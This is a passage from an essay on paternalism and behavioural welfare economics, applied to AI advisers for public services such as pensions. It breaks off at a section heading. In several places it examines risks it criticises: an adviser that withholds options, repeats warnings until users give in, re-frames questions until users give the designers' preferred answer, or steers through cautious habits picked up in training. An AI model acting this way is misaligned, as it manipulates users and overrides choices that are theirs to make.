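Dworkin's clear cases of interference include lying to people, withholding information they have a right to, and imposing conditions on them. A warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone. When the 58-year-old wanted to withdraw their whole £40,000 pension, the paternalistic adviser told them that the money may have to last a long time, which only gave them a reason to wait. It also refused to explain the withdrawal until they had booked an appointment. This refusal imposed a condition, and it was the only part of the reply that was paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. The paternalistic design includes both parts because the adviser is trying to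 influence the person's decision in each.

On Seana Shiffrin's (2000) account, which Begon sets out in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because they think their own judgement is better. This substitution is what makes paternalism wrong, and it needn't restrict anyone's liberty. If I refuse to help a friend build some shelves because I think he should learn carpentry and won't do so without a push, I am being paternalistic, even though he had no right to my help. An adviser that could fill in a pension form but makes the user do it for the practice is being paternalistic in the same way.

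Shiffrin also thinks that giving people an option can be paternalistic if they have asked not to have it. This is a difficulty for the neutral design. Suppose a user says, "Leave out the cash option, I know I'd blow it," and a neutral adviser lists it anyway because its designers believe everyone should face the full range of choices. The designers have then overruled the user about how to run their own life.

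Jonathan Quong (2011) gives a narrower account, in which a paternalist must be trying to benefit the other person and must doubt their ability to decide well even with the relevant information. If someone does not know that a large withdrawal can push them into the 40% tax band, telling them is no insult, because they have not reasoned badly. Quong's test suits an adviser better than Shiffrin's because it distinguishes supplying a missing fact from distrusting what the user will do with it.

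### Whether advice can be paternalistic

John Stuart Mill thought that people may reason with an adult, persuade him or even entreat him for his own good, but may not compel him. Cholbi (2016) takes these remarks to suggest that paternalism is wrong when it influences people by means other than reasons. If that is right, an adviser that only gives reasons never commits this wrong.

George Tsai (2014) argues that offering someone reasons is paternalistic if the person offering them acts out of concern and distrust, conveys that the other person can't find or weigh reasons well enough alone, and takes away a chance for the other person to think the matter through independently (quoted in Fleisje, *Paternalistic persuasion*, 2023). A reply to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that it is wrong because it goes against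 the person's will.

**It volunteers a warning.** The 58-year-old asks only how to withdraw the pot, and the adviser adds that the money may have to last 30 years. If everyone who asks gets the same sentence, it implies nothing about this user's ability to think, and a single sentence leaves them room to think for themselves. The warning therefore fails at least two of Tsai's conditions for paternalism. However, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that unsolicited advice can come too early, before people have had a chance to consider the question, or too late, when they have already committed themselves and it mostly tells them that they chose badly. The best time for the warning is probably after the adviser has answered the question and before the user sends the form.

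An adviser can become paternalistic by repeating a warning. Fleisje drew on about 200 video recordings of hospital consultations in Norway, ten of which involved a patient who was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. In one, a man due to have a kidney stone operation wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block. The doctor asked about his fears, gave good reasons for the block, and kept arguing until he hesitantly agreed. Fleisje thinks the doctor respected him while she was trying to change his mind, but became paternalistic when she pressed for his consent even though he still disagreed. An adviser can likewise explain the tax again if the user seems to have misunderstood it. But once the user has said "I understand, and I want the money now", another warning gives them no new reason and can work only by wearing them down. Designers have to limit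 how often the software repeats a warning, because it won't stop out of tiredness or embarrassment as a person might.

**It withholds an option.** A user asks for all the ways to take a pension, and the adviser leaves out taking the whole pot at once. Dworkin, Shiffrin and Quong would all have to call this paternalistic, and it is the hardest of the three for a user to notice. In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi gives another reason to avoid it. People form beliefs from all their evidence, so interfering with part of it, even to make their beliefs more accurate, may distort other conclusions that the person interfering never considered. For example, a user who doesn't know they can take the whole pot may borrow at 25% interest to repair the roof. To rule that out, the adviser would have to know far more about the user than it usually does.

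### Soft and hard paternalism, and means and ends

Mill thought a passer-by may grab a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would hold him only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows the danger and wants to cross.

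Joel Feinberg (1986) argued that a soft paternalist should check whether a person's choice is voluntary. A choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is acting under coercion, lacks relevant facts, is in a disturbed emotional state, has reasoned badly or has not considered the decision carefully. Someone emptying a pension on a fraudster's instructions does not know that they are being defrauded, so almost any theory allows the adviser to step in and ask questions.

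Few decisions, however, pass all of Feinberg's tests. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and Richard Arneson (2005) objected that soft paternalism then makes an enormous moral difference depend on whether a choice falls just above or just below the threshold for being voluntary enough. Arneson also pointed out that some people have a settled preference for deciding on impulse. Feinberg's view therefore gives an adviser good reason to ask whether users understand what they are doing, but no clear point at which to stop asking.

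A separate distinction concerns what the paternalist thinks the person has got wrong. Le Grand and New (2015), in *Government paternalism*, distinguish means paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their own aims, from ends paternalism, which replaces their aims with better ones. Dworkin illustrates this with road safety. Making someone wear a seatbelt is means paternalism if they care more about safety than convenience and simply don't bother. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet is ends paternalism if he really does prefer the wind in his hair. (Some writers call means paternalism "soft", which causes endless confusion with Feinberg's term.)

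Le Grand and New defend means paternalism, which most people would probably find easier to accept than ends paternalism. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a user wants to cash in their pension because money in the bank makes them feel secure. Cashing it in is a poor means to security if the user wants enough to live on at 80, but a rather good one if they want to stop lying awake worrying about the stock market.

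Thaler and Sunstein's standard concerns the means people choose to reach their own ends. They want to influence people's choices to make them better off "as judged by themselves", without removing options. Dworkin thinks this hardly counts as paternalism, because changing how options are presented often interferes with nobody, and he thinks "benevolence" would describe it just as well. The standard would still prevent an adviser from steering someone away from visiting their sister in Australia if, on reflection, they would still want to go. It is hard to apply when a person's choices are inconsistent, because the designers must then decide which choices reveal what that person really wants.

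### The case for a paternalistic adviser

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) traces the modern debate to research on how people depart from perfect rationality. Many of people's mistakes lean in the same direction. For example, employees who would like to save for retirement often fail to join a pension scheme, while very few join by accident. A designer who knows which way people tend to go wrong can help many of them without knowing much about any of them. If the mistakes were random, the designer could do little about them without knowing each person.

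Mill valued letting people make their own mistakes partly because they learn from them. This argument is stronger for choices people repeat, such as where to eat, than for retirement, which most people do only once. Someone who empties a pension at 58 and regrets it at 70 can't use the lesson. They also have fewer choices at 70 than if they had kept the pension, so a person who cares about autonomy over a whole life has a reason to favour some interference at 58. Dworkin describes a related argument that we would all agree in advance to certain restrictions, such as compulsory seatbelts, because we know we tend to give the future too little weight.

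The same mistake also does more harm to people who have less. The £1,946 that the 58-year-old could save by splitting the withdrawal is more than three weeks' pay before tax on a £30,000 salary, but less than one week's pay on £120,000. The better-paid person is also more likely to have an accountant. A neutral adviser gives both of them the same explanation, and whoever already understands pensions will get more out of it, even though a public service exists largely for people who don't.

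This fairness argument is the best of the three, but it supports helping people more clearly than it supports pushing them. Many costly mistakes happen because people don't know something, such as that they can leave part of the pot where it is. A neutral adviser can fix that by telling them, and a user-directed adviser can also recommend the split withdrawal. The separate case for a paternalistic adviser covers only the mistakes people would keep making after a clear explanation and an offer of a recommendation. Nobody knows how common these mistakes are among users of an AI adviser, and a public body should try to find out before it builds an adviser that pushes people.

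### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) argues that coercion can be justified when people predictably defeat their own aims, even after a nudge. She would ban cigarettes. She sets four tests for a coercive measure: it must prevent something that conflicts with people's long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result. Her support for coercion puts her at the far end of the debate, but like Thaler and Sunstein, she wants to help people get what they want in the long run.

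An adviser can't ban anything, and users can ignore it and ring their pension provider. But the law already stops most people from drawing a pension before 55. The tax relief on those savings also helps justify that restriction. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein allows that supporters of nudging might accept mandates where the evidence is very strong, and mentions retirement saving as a possible case. If a choice is so harmful that nobody should make it, Parliament can publicly debate banning it. It would be much worse for an adviser to impose the same ban unofficially by making the option hard to find.

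### Four objections and how defenders answer them

Many people dislike paternalism because it is insulting. Quong argues that it treats adults as unable to pursue their own good, and so denies their standing as equals. Turner (2024) replies in *Paternalism at a Distance* that acting on a well-founded judgement about someone's reasoning or willpower does not lower their moral status. Other defenders add that everybody, including officials, reasons badly some of the time, so a rule that allows for this singles nobody out. These replies work for a rule that covers everyone, but less well for a chatbot that decides mid-conversation that a particular user needs a push. Turner also concedes that people have reason to worry if the policymakers behind paternalistic measures feel superior to them.

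A second worry is that even a judgement that is usually right may do more harm than good when a public service applies it to everyone. Suppose a push to leave the pot invested gains £2,000 for each person who was about to make a mistake, but costs £8,000 for each person who had a good reason to withdraw, such as clearing expensive debts. The push then does net good only if more than four in five of the people it sways were making a mistake. *Some challenges to the new paternalism* lists this sort of state failure among the main objections to means paternalism. Defenders usually answer that people can ignore a nudge, and Sunstein says that those who do may well have good reasons. But the people least likely to ignore an official-sounding adviser are probably those with the least confidence about money, whom paternalism was supposed to protect under the argument from fairness.

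The uniformity objection is that one intervention can't suit everybody, and Quong thinks it disrespectful for the state to treat people alike when they differ in ways that matter. AI gives defenders of paternalism a new answer, since an AI adviser can ask about a person's circumstances before it intervenes. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* explores how personalised nudges could serve each person's own ends. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues for AI "choice engines" that help consumers overcome missing information and bias while leaving them a great deal of freedom to choose.

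This answer undermines one of the replies to the charge of disrespect. Turner thinks general rules are more respectful than tailored ones, because they keep the state at a distance and reduce the risk of stigma. Reading that people often underestimate how long they will live is much less personal than having a government chatbot tell you that, given your spending last month, you should not have the money yet. The more precisely the adviser tailors its push, the more it passes judgement on one person. Asking users what they want and then serving it avoids the problem, but that design is close to user-directed.

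Finally, officials may say a policy is good for people when its real purpose is to save money. A health service's chatbot might encourage users to look after a bad back at home, which spares them a wasted trip and also saves an appointment. Dworkin's definition requires that the only motive be the person's good, so a push that officials chose to save money isn't paternalism. Users can't tell which motive is behind the advice. An adviser that is allowed to push users for their own good can therefore also push them openly to cut spending, and present this as care.

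The main defence is disclosure. Dworkin quotes Sunstein's condition that officials should not hide their reforms from the public and should allow scrutiny of them. For the health chatbot, this would mean publishing the instruction to recommend home care, the medical evidence for it and the money it saves. Doctors and patient groups could then check this information, though the conflict of interest would remain.

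### Whether the paternalist is a state, a charity or a machine

Some people object to the state giving even mild health advice. A report for the Faculty of Public Health distinguishes this complaint from the objection to coercing competent adults and from the fear that gentle policies will lead to harsher ones. The state has unusual power, but people can vote out a government that treats them like children. The distance Turner describes also makes a general warning from a public body less personal than the same warning from a relative.

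*Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* reports that the tests proposed by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two critics of paternalism, include whether an intervention is invited, whether the person has alternatives, and whether it is coercive. On these tests, it counts in a charity's favour that it cannot compel anyone and that people can often go to another one. Someone who rings a stop-smoking charity has more or less asked for pressure, and if they have consented to it, Dworkin would not call it paternalism. If a charity is the only source of free debt advice in a town, the fact that people came to it does much less to justify pressure.

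*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) argues that AI systems can exercise all the traditional kinds of paternalism. The philosopher Michael Kühler had argued, to the contrary, that health apps could not practise either means or ends paternalism, because they can't tell whether a user values health for itself or for the sake of something else. Kühler also doubted that an app could check whether a choice was autonomous. Hofmann replies that AI systems can predict people's preferences and test their understanding before they go ahead. Hofmann seems right about chatbots, since they can ask the user, although even a good prediction based on what similar people prefer is not the same as the user's own answer.

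Hofmann finds algorithmic paternalism special because it seems to have no "pater", no agent with intentions behind it. This is only partly true of a public-interest adviser. If the operator instructs the adviser to encourage people to keep their pensions invested, somebody wrote that instruction and can defend it. But nobody at the public body chose the caution that comes from the model's training. The developer may have wanted to protect users, or to protect itself from complaints. Hofmann also questions whose interests such systems serve. By Dworkin's definition, caution meant to protect the developer would not be paternalistic, but the user would get the same cautious response. A public body should therefore write down each way it intends the adviser to steer users, with a reason, and treat any other steering found in testing as a fault.

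Ranking options can also impose an aim on users without any argument for it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by its quality. A patient who would rather have six good months than nine bad ones would find their preferred treatment lower on the list, with no sign that a value judgement had put it there. Similarly, a pensions adviser that ranked options by income at 80 would place the preferred option lower for someone who would rather spend the money earlier on a trip to Australia.

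*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns of a larger risk, that AI nudging on a huge scale will weaken the way people learn by trying different things and become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". That seems overblown for one free pensions service. It is more plausible if a few models advise most of the population on everything, because people who would once have made different mistakes and learned from each other's would all be nudged the same way.

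A more immediate danger is that the adviser becomes the only way to get a service. Hofmann describes a municipal AI scheduling system that residents must use to get public benefits, even if they object to its conditions. In that setting, a suggestion to wait becomes a requirement, because the user can't bypass it. A public body that wants its adviser to steer people's choices should keep a telephone line or a plain form available for those who have heard the advice and don't want to follow it.

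## Judging what is good for people who choose inconsistently

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that people should end up better off "as judged by themselves". This gives an adviser little guidance when its users answer the same question differently depending on how or when it is asked. Behavioural welfare economists try to work out what is good for people who choose this way.

### Why economists read welfare from choice

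Economists mostly try to infer what is good for people from what they choose, rather than decide it for them. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim sets out three premises behind this approach: each of us is the best judge of our own wellbeing, stable and coherent preferences govern our judgements, and when we choose, we try to benefit ourselves. Suppose a policy would lead someone to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. An economist who accepts these premises would judge whether the change is good for that person by finding out which lunch they would choose.

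An adviser that worked this way would not need a theory of what makes a retirement good. If the 58-year-old would take the £40,000 in cash, the adviser would conclude that cash was better for them.

The problem lies in the premise about stable preferences. A frame is a feature of how someone presents a choice, such as order, default or timing, that does not change the options. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would sell it for, while others said how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups could go home with either a mug or cash, yet the median value was $7.12 among students who already had the mug and $3.12 among the others. The gap looks irrational, but the experiment does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12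 too low. An official who had to give every student either a mug or $5 could cite the students' choices to defend either decision.

### Present bias in numbers

For pensions, the frame that matters most is probably timing. Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that people later reverse plans they made in advance. Economists often model it by multiplying the value of everything in the future by a number called β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1:

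value today = u(now) + β × [δ × u(next year) + δ² × u(the year after) + …]

Here u is the value of what the person gets in each year, and δ (delta) is ordinary discounting, which makes each further year count a little less. To keep the sums simple, let β be 0.7 and δ be 1, so that β is the only discounting. Assume that the person spends money when it arrives and values every pound equally.

Suppose this person can have £10,000 on a certain date or £13,000 a year after that.

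| When someone asks | Value of the £10,000 | Value of the £13,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the £10,000 is due | 0.7 × 10,000 = £7,000 | 0.7 × 13,000 = £9,100 | Wait for £13,000 |
| On the day the £10,000 is due | £10,000 | 0.7 × 13,000 = £9,100 | Take £10,000 |

A year ahead, both sums lie in the future, so the person discounts each by 30% and prefers the larger one. On the day the smaller sum is due, the person discounts only the £13,000, although the sums and the wait between them have not changed.

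Calling a preference for the present a "bias" presupposes that it is a mistake. Many economists treat the answer given in advance as what the person really wants, and β as an error. Bernheim objects that people could equally be said to over-intellectualise when they plan, and to find happiness by living in the moment. He wonders whether economists who favour the long view are successful workaholics who want everyone else to be the same. The user who wants to visit a sister in Australia while they can both still travel may be right about what matters to them.

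### What each design would do with the two answers

Suppose a user told the adviser a year ago that they would wait for the £13,000, and today they ask for the £10,000.

A neutral adviser would explain both options again. It could remind the user of last year's answer, which they may have forgotten, but it would also have to remind people who have switched the other way, because reminding only those who now want cash would be steering.

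A paternalistic adviser would probably treat last year's answer as the user's real aim and today's as a lapse. It might ask the user to think for a week, or it might have encouraged them a year ago to commit to waiting for the £13,000. Its designers would call this means paternalism, because the user had planned to wait. But if the user has since come to care more about having the money now, it is ends paternalism. The adviser can't tell which it is from the two answers, because the user would give the same ones in either case.

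Designers might choose the user-directed design partly to avoid such judgements, but here the user has stated two aims and the adviser can serve only one. The obvious rule is to follow the latest instruction, and it is usually a good one because people are entitled to change their minds. But if the user has present bias, an adviser following this rule will always serve the impatient aim.

### Bernheim and Rangel's ranking

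*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices is the real one. It describes every decision by a pair, (X, d). The choice set, X, is the options on offer. The frame, d, is anything about the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner choosing on the person's behalf would ignore.

To compare two options, x and y, the analyst looks at every decision in which both were available, under every frame. If the person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y, written x P* y. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, neither ranks above the other, and the analyst has to accept that.

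The rule is cautious, but it has useful properties. Bernheim and Rangel prove that its rankings never form a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x, however erratic the person's choices are. If someone picks an option under a frame that counts, the rule also never ranks another option in that set above it. Every other rule with this second property ranks fewer pairs of options. For people whose choices don't depend on the frame, the method gives the same results as ordinary welfare economics.

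In the example, X contains £10,000 on the date and £13,000 a year later, and d is the time of asking. The person picks £13,000 under one frame and £10,000 under the other, so there is no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel also give a general test for people with present bias. Plan A ranks above plan B only if A's value still exceeds B's when, for A alone, the analyst applies β once for every year of delay instead of just once. The analyst does this from the earliest date:

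- waiting would have to be worth more than £7,000, but 0.7 × 0.7 × 13,000 is only £6,370
- taking the cash would have to be worth more than £9,100, but 0.7 × 10,000 is only £7,000

The answer depends on the size of the later sum. If it were above about £14,286 (10,000 divided by 0.7), the person would wait no matter when they were asked, and the method would rank waiting higher. If it were below £10,000, they would never wait. Between those amounts, an adviser using the method has no grounds for calling either choice a mistake. It could therefore recommend waiting for £15,000 but not for £13,000.

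The method may rank very few retirement options. The test applies β repeatedly because people can take a decision in steps and favour the present at each one. Consider someone with a mild bias (β = 0.95) that favours today over every later day. In a single decision, they would give up £10,000 today for anything above £10,526 in 30 days. But the test uses 0.95 to the power of 30, which is about 0.215, so the later sum has to exceed roughly £46,600 before waiting ranks higher. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods like these, their ranking may help with brief procrastination but not with retirement. They consider ignoring decisions that people take in steps. This would remove the £46,600 threshold but would not resolve the conflict over £13,000, because the person made a single decision each time.

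Counting answers also fails to break the tie, because the result depends on when the adviser asks. If it asked every month for a year, it would collect twelve answers in favour of waiting and then one, on the day, in favour of cash. If it asked every hour on the day, most answers would favour cash. Bernheim and Rangel add that a majority proves little, because a rare frame may be the best one for making a decision.

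The adviser could instead ask the user which answer should count, but the reply would also depend on when the adviser asked. This user would favour the advance answer if asked a year ahead and the later answer if asked on the day.

### Discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel leave out choices when evidence shows the person misunderstood what was on offer. They give the example of someone who picks one option after hearing all of a description and another after getting part of it in writing. If it turns out the room was too dark to read, we should trust the choice made after hearing it all.

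Bernheim turns this into a two-part definition of a mistake. The person's understanding of the options must conflict with information they had, and they must choose differently once they understand the options correctly. Because the definition does not rely on "true" preferences, it avoids the circular reasoning of economists who, as often happens, identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and identify true preferences from choices that are not mistakes. Regret alone does not establish a mistake. "I wish I'd waited" may only mean that the person sees things differently now, while "I thought the £13,000 was before tax" points to an actual error.

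A misunderstanding can lead to the same choices as present bias. Suppose a user has no present bias but thinks that any promise of future money has a 30% chance of falling through, whether it is due in one year or two. A year ahead, the two sums are worth £7,000 and £9,100 to this user on average, so the user chooses the £13,000. On the day the £10,000 is due, it is certain and the £13,000 is still worth £9,100, so the user switches to the £10,000, as the person with a β of 0.7 does.

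If the law guarantees the £13,000, the adviser can explain this, check that the user has understood, and ask again. If the user now decides to wait, the earlier request for cash was a mistake and no longer counts. In every remaining choice, the user prefers to wait, so waiting ranks higher. If the user understands the guarantee and still wants the cash, the user's choices still conflict.

Discarding choices based on mistakes doesn't always favour waiting. Someone may have planned to wait because they wrongly believed they could borrow against the £13,000 in an emergency. Once that advance answer is discarded, taking the cash may rank higher.

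A claim that people misunderstood a choice needs real evidence. Bernheim criticises a study of sales tax by Raj Chetty and colleagues (2009), who found that shoppers bought less when the price on the shelf included the tax. They treated purchases made without the tax on the label as mistakes. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, so Bernheim thinks they assumed the misunderstanding instead of proving it. A public body could easily do the same by treating the decision to cash in a pension as proof that the person doesn't understand pensions.

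### Putting a price on a mistake

Economists with good evidence of a mistake can estimate what it costs the person who makes it. Bernheim describes an experiment he ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi that used pairs of equivalent investments. In a typical pair, one investment earns 6% a day on $10, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. The two are worth almost the same, because $10 grows to $23.97, but only the first requires arithmetic to value.

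Suppose someone who fails a test on compound interest would pay up to $15 for an investment described in terms of compound interest, but up to $20 for one that states the same payout plainly. Their mistake can then cost them up to $5. If the first investment is on sale for $17, they turn it down and lose $3, judged by what they would pay for the second. This method doesn't require a theory of how they value risk or time.

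The experimenters used it to test a lesson on compound interest. People learned the material, said they were using it, and changed their valuations in the direction that should have corrected the usual error, but overall they were no better off. They had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and not to the substance, so their valuations changed whether or not they needed correcting. A public body that looked only at test scores, or at whether people had become keener to invest, would have called the lesson a success.

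This method cannot settle the £13,000 case if the user understands both options. Judged on the day, waiting costs £900, the difference between £10,000 and £9,100. Judged a year ahead, taking the cash costs £2,100. An official could subtract one from the other and conclude that waiting is better by £1,200 only by giving the two judgements equal weight, and the dispute is about how much weight each deserves.

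### Using informed choices as the benchmark

Another approach is to see what well-informed people choose. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues found that American pharmacists bought national brands of headache remedy instead of equivalent shop brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. Pharmacists need the same things from a headache remedy as everyone else, so it is reasonable to infer that many shoppers are paying extra by mistake. This approach is harder to apply to pensions because financial experts tend to earn more than the people a public service exists to help, so the experts' own pension choices suit richer people.

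Bernheim's version imagines one person, Norman, in different settings. Norman knows little about money. Left alone, he saves nothing. After seeing government advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships, he saves 10% of his income. Neither choice is much of a guide to what is good for him, because he understands too little in both cases. Then an expert explains the decision clearly without recommending anything, and he chooses to save 8%. If he is still informed but can choose only 0% or 10%, he takes 10%. The advertisements therefore make him better off, by the standard of his own informed choice.

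A public body could therefore use neutral advisers to hold long sessions with a few hundred people picked at random, see what they choose, and only then decide whether a quick push for everyone else is justified and in which direction. A Pension Wise appointment already comes close to such a session. The results would still describe a group, and some people in it would choose differently from the rest. The sessions also wouldn't remove present bias, since a fully informed person can plan to wait and then take the cash.

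### Asking people how they feel

The adviser's operator could also set choices aside and ask people who emptied their pensions ten years ago how satisfied they are with their lives. Bernheim sees several problems with relying on such answers. For example, people who have had a colostomy report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. They may have reset the scale so that a middling score means normal life after the operation. A 70-year-old who has got used to living on very little might do the same.

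Surveys also require a judgment about time. Researchers can ask people how they feel every day for decades, but to add up the answers, they must decide how much a good day at 58 counts against a bad one at 80, which is the same question the user with two answers has not settled.

Bernheim would still use such surveys, as evidence of what people would choose if they knew what to expect. If people misjudge how much they will hate a long commute, for example, the feelings of existing commuters can help predict what a better-informed house buyer would do. A pensions adviser could similarly tell users how people who made each choice felt about it later, and let the users decide how much weight to give that.

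### The objection to an inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists handle inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and critics also speak of laundered preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that the approach presupposes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Nobody has given a psychological explanation of where this agent's preferences would come from.

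They illustrate the objection with Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. But he still has to weigh enjoyment against health, and there may be no correct way to do it. If he then follows a slight inclination towards whichever is more prominent, he breaks no rule of reasoning. A cafeteria manager who asks what a perfectly rational Joe would want may therefore get no answer.

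Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. An accidental extra tax bill is a similar mistake. Their criticism applies most directly to an adviser that treats the patient answer about the £13,000 as what the user really wants and β as interference. It applies much less to Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which does not depend on hidden preferences. Bernheim calls true preferences a fiction. He thinks people weigh things up only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights can vary with the occasion.

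Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that defenders of purification don't need to claim that an inner agent is reasoning, hidden, inside a person's head. They can instead appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, consistency is a standard for judging people's preferences from outside.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have consistent preferences but shows that this defence doesn't settle which ones. There may be several equally good ways to become consistent. Someone might waver between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near the countryside. Perhaps they ought to make up their mind, but their current preferences may not determine which flat they should choose. Until they decide, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them.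 Similarly, the user with a β of 0.7 could become consistent by always waiting or by always taking the cash.

If an official then chooses for them, the official's own values are likely to determine the choice. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, likewise deny that inconsistency entitles officials to pick one of someone's preferences and call it the true one. Thoma allows that a government may want to favour health or thrift when people's own wishes leave the matter open, but it should then do so openly and under democratic control, and stop claiming that it is only helping people get what they want. This seems the right rule for a public-interest adviser.

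Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An analyst tidies up inconsistent data to fit a simple model, without claiming to have found anyone's real preferences. A pensions adviser that charts future income has to treat the future in some consistent way, and it could say so next to the chart. Sugden would go further and judge policies by the opportunities they give people. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limits of his alternative.

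### What officials would have to know

Even if there is a fact about what each person wants, officials may be unable to find it out. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, take their argument from Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman argue that officials who want to correct people's choices would have to know:

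- what people truly prefer
- how strong each of their biases is
- what they already do to control themselves
- how their biases affect one another
- whether outside help would weaken their self-control
- how all of this varies from person to person

The £13,000 example shows how much an adviser would need to know. Anyone with a β above about 0.77 (10,000 divided by 13,000) already waits, so a push can't help them. Someone with a β of 0.7 may have already solved the problem by asking a partner to look after the money, and may stop doing so if a government service takes over. Biases can also cancel out. A person who is impatient but also too frightened of running out of money may save about the right amount, and an adviser that corrected only the impatience would make them save too much. Rizzo and Whitman cite research on consumers who later regret having been too farsighted, a problem they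 say writers on paternalism ignore. They expect officials who lack this knowledge to fall back on their own preferences.

Their argument is strong against fine-tuned policies, but some corrections need very little knowledge. An adviser can warn someone about an avoidable tax bill without measuring their β. Identifying a mistake by Bernheim's definition also takes fairly little knowledge. The analyst needs to know that someone misunderstood and would otherwise have chosen differently, but not what they wrongly believed or why. A randomised trial can show whether a push moves people towards the choices they make when well informed, without separating out each bias. It would not show which individuals the push had harmed, so the last item on the list remains a problem.

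In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021), a reply to Sunstein, Rizzo and Whitman said that exchanging generalisations had become unproductive and that it was time to examine details. For a public adviser, this would mean naming the mistake each push is meant to correct and producing evidence of how many users make it.

### What an AI adviser could learn from a conversation

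A survey usually asks everyone the same questions, and a regulator sees mostly totals, such as how many people emptied their pensions last year. In *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (2019), Rizzo and Whitman stress that officials lack local knowledge, which concerns particular circumstances, and tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. A conversation can supply some of this local knowledge. The user may mention a leaking roof, in which case they have not been inconsistent, because their circumstances have changed since they made the plan. Or they may say that they don't trust the provider to pay.

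An adviser can also test whether users understand a choice as they make it. It could ask them to explain in their own words what will happen to their tax, and correct any mistakes. Their explanations are the kind of evidence Bernheim and Rangel need before they discard a choice, and would be very expensive for a regulator to collect by other means.

The adviser could vary how it frames the choice, for example by asking, "If this money were due next year instead of today, would you still take the smaller amount?" If the user says yes, and gives the same answer when the options are in a different order, the adviser has some reason to think the preference is firm. If the answers conflict, it can point this out and let the user think about it. A user-directed adviser would then know when to recommend something confidently and when to ask more questions.

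This approach has limits. The question about next year is hypothetical, and Bernheim warns that hypothetical choices differ systematically from real ones. Every question also frames the decision. Asking people to picture life at 80 just before they decide will make them give old age more weight, and asking about their sister in Australia will make them give it less. An adviser could keep trying new frames until the user gave the answer its designers wanted, and then record that answer as the user's considered view.

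Some researchers want AI to infer people's motives without asking. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups observations of what someone does on a computer, infers a motive behind each group, and then combines those motives into broader ones. One example is a student who has ChatGPT do their homework even though they want to learn the subject. An ordinary assistant would do the homework, while this system might set aside time in the student's calendar for studying.

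In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions scored higher for depth than those of an earlier method (1.17 compared with −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a separate trial, Zhao and colleagues' system observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and then proposed actions on their behalf. These actions met the participants' underlying needs better than those of a comparison system and were just as useful immediately.

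A public pensions adviser could not reasonably watch people's screens for days, but it could look for patterns across a user's past conversations. It might notice that someone asks about cashing in their pension whenever the stock market falls. This would be worth mentioning, as long as the user could say the adviser was wrong. If the adviser acted on the motive it had inferred despite the user's objection, it would still be purifying preferences, even though it had more data.

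A complete record of the user's choices would not resolve the conflict over the £13,000 either. The adviser could use it to estimate β precisely and predict that the user will plan to wait and then ask for the cash, but not to determine whether the plan or the request deserves more weight. The adviser could tell the user about this pattern a year ahead, while there is still time to decide what to do about it.

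## Nudging people towards guidance and towards outcomes

When an adviser cannot tell which of two choices is better for a user, it can still encourage the user to stop and think. British pension providers already have to do something similar by law. When someone applies to take money out, the provider must tell them about Pension Wise and, in most cases, offer to book an appointment. The government calls this the "stronger nudge".

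### What counts as a nudge

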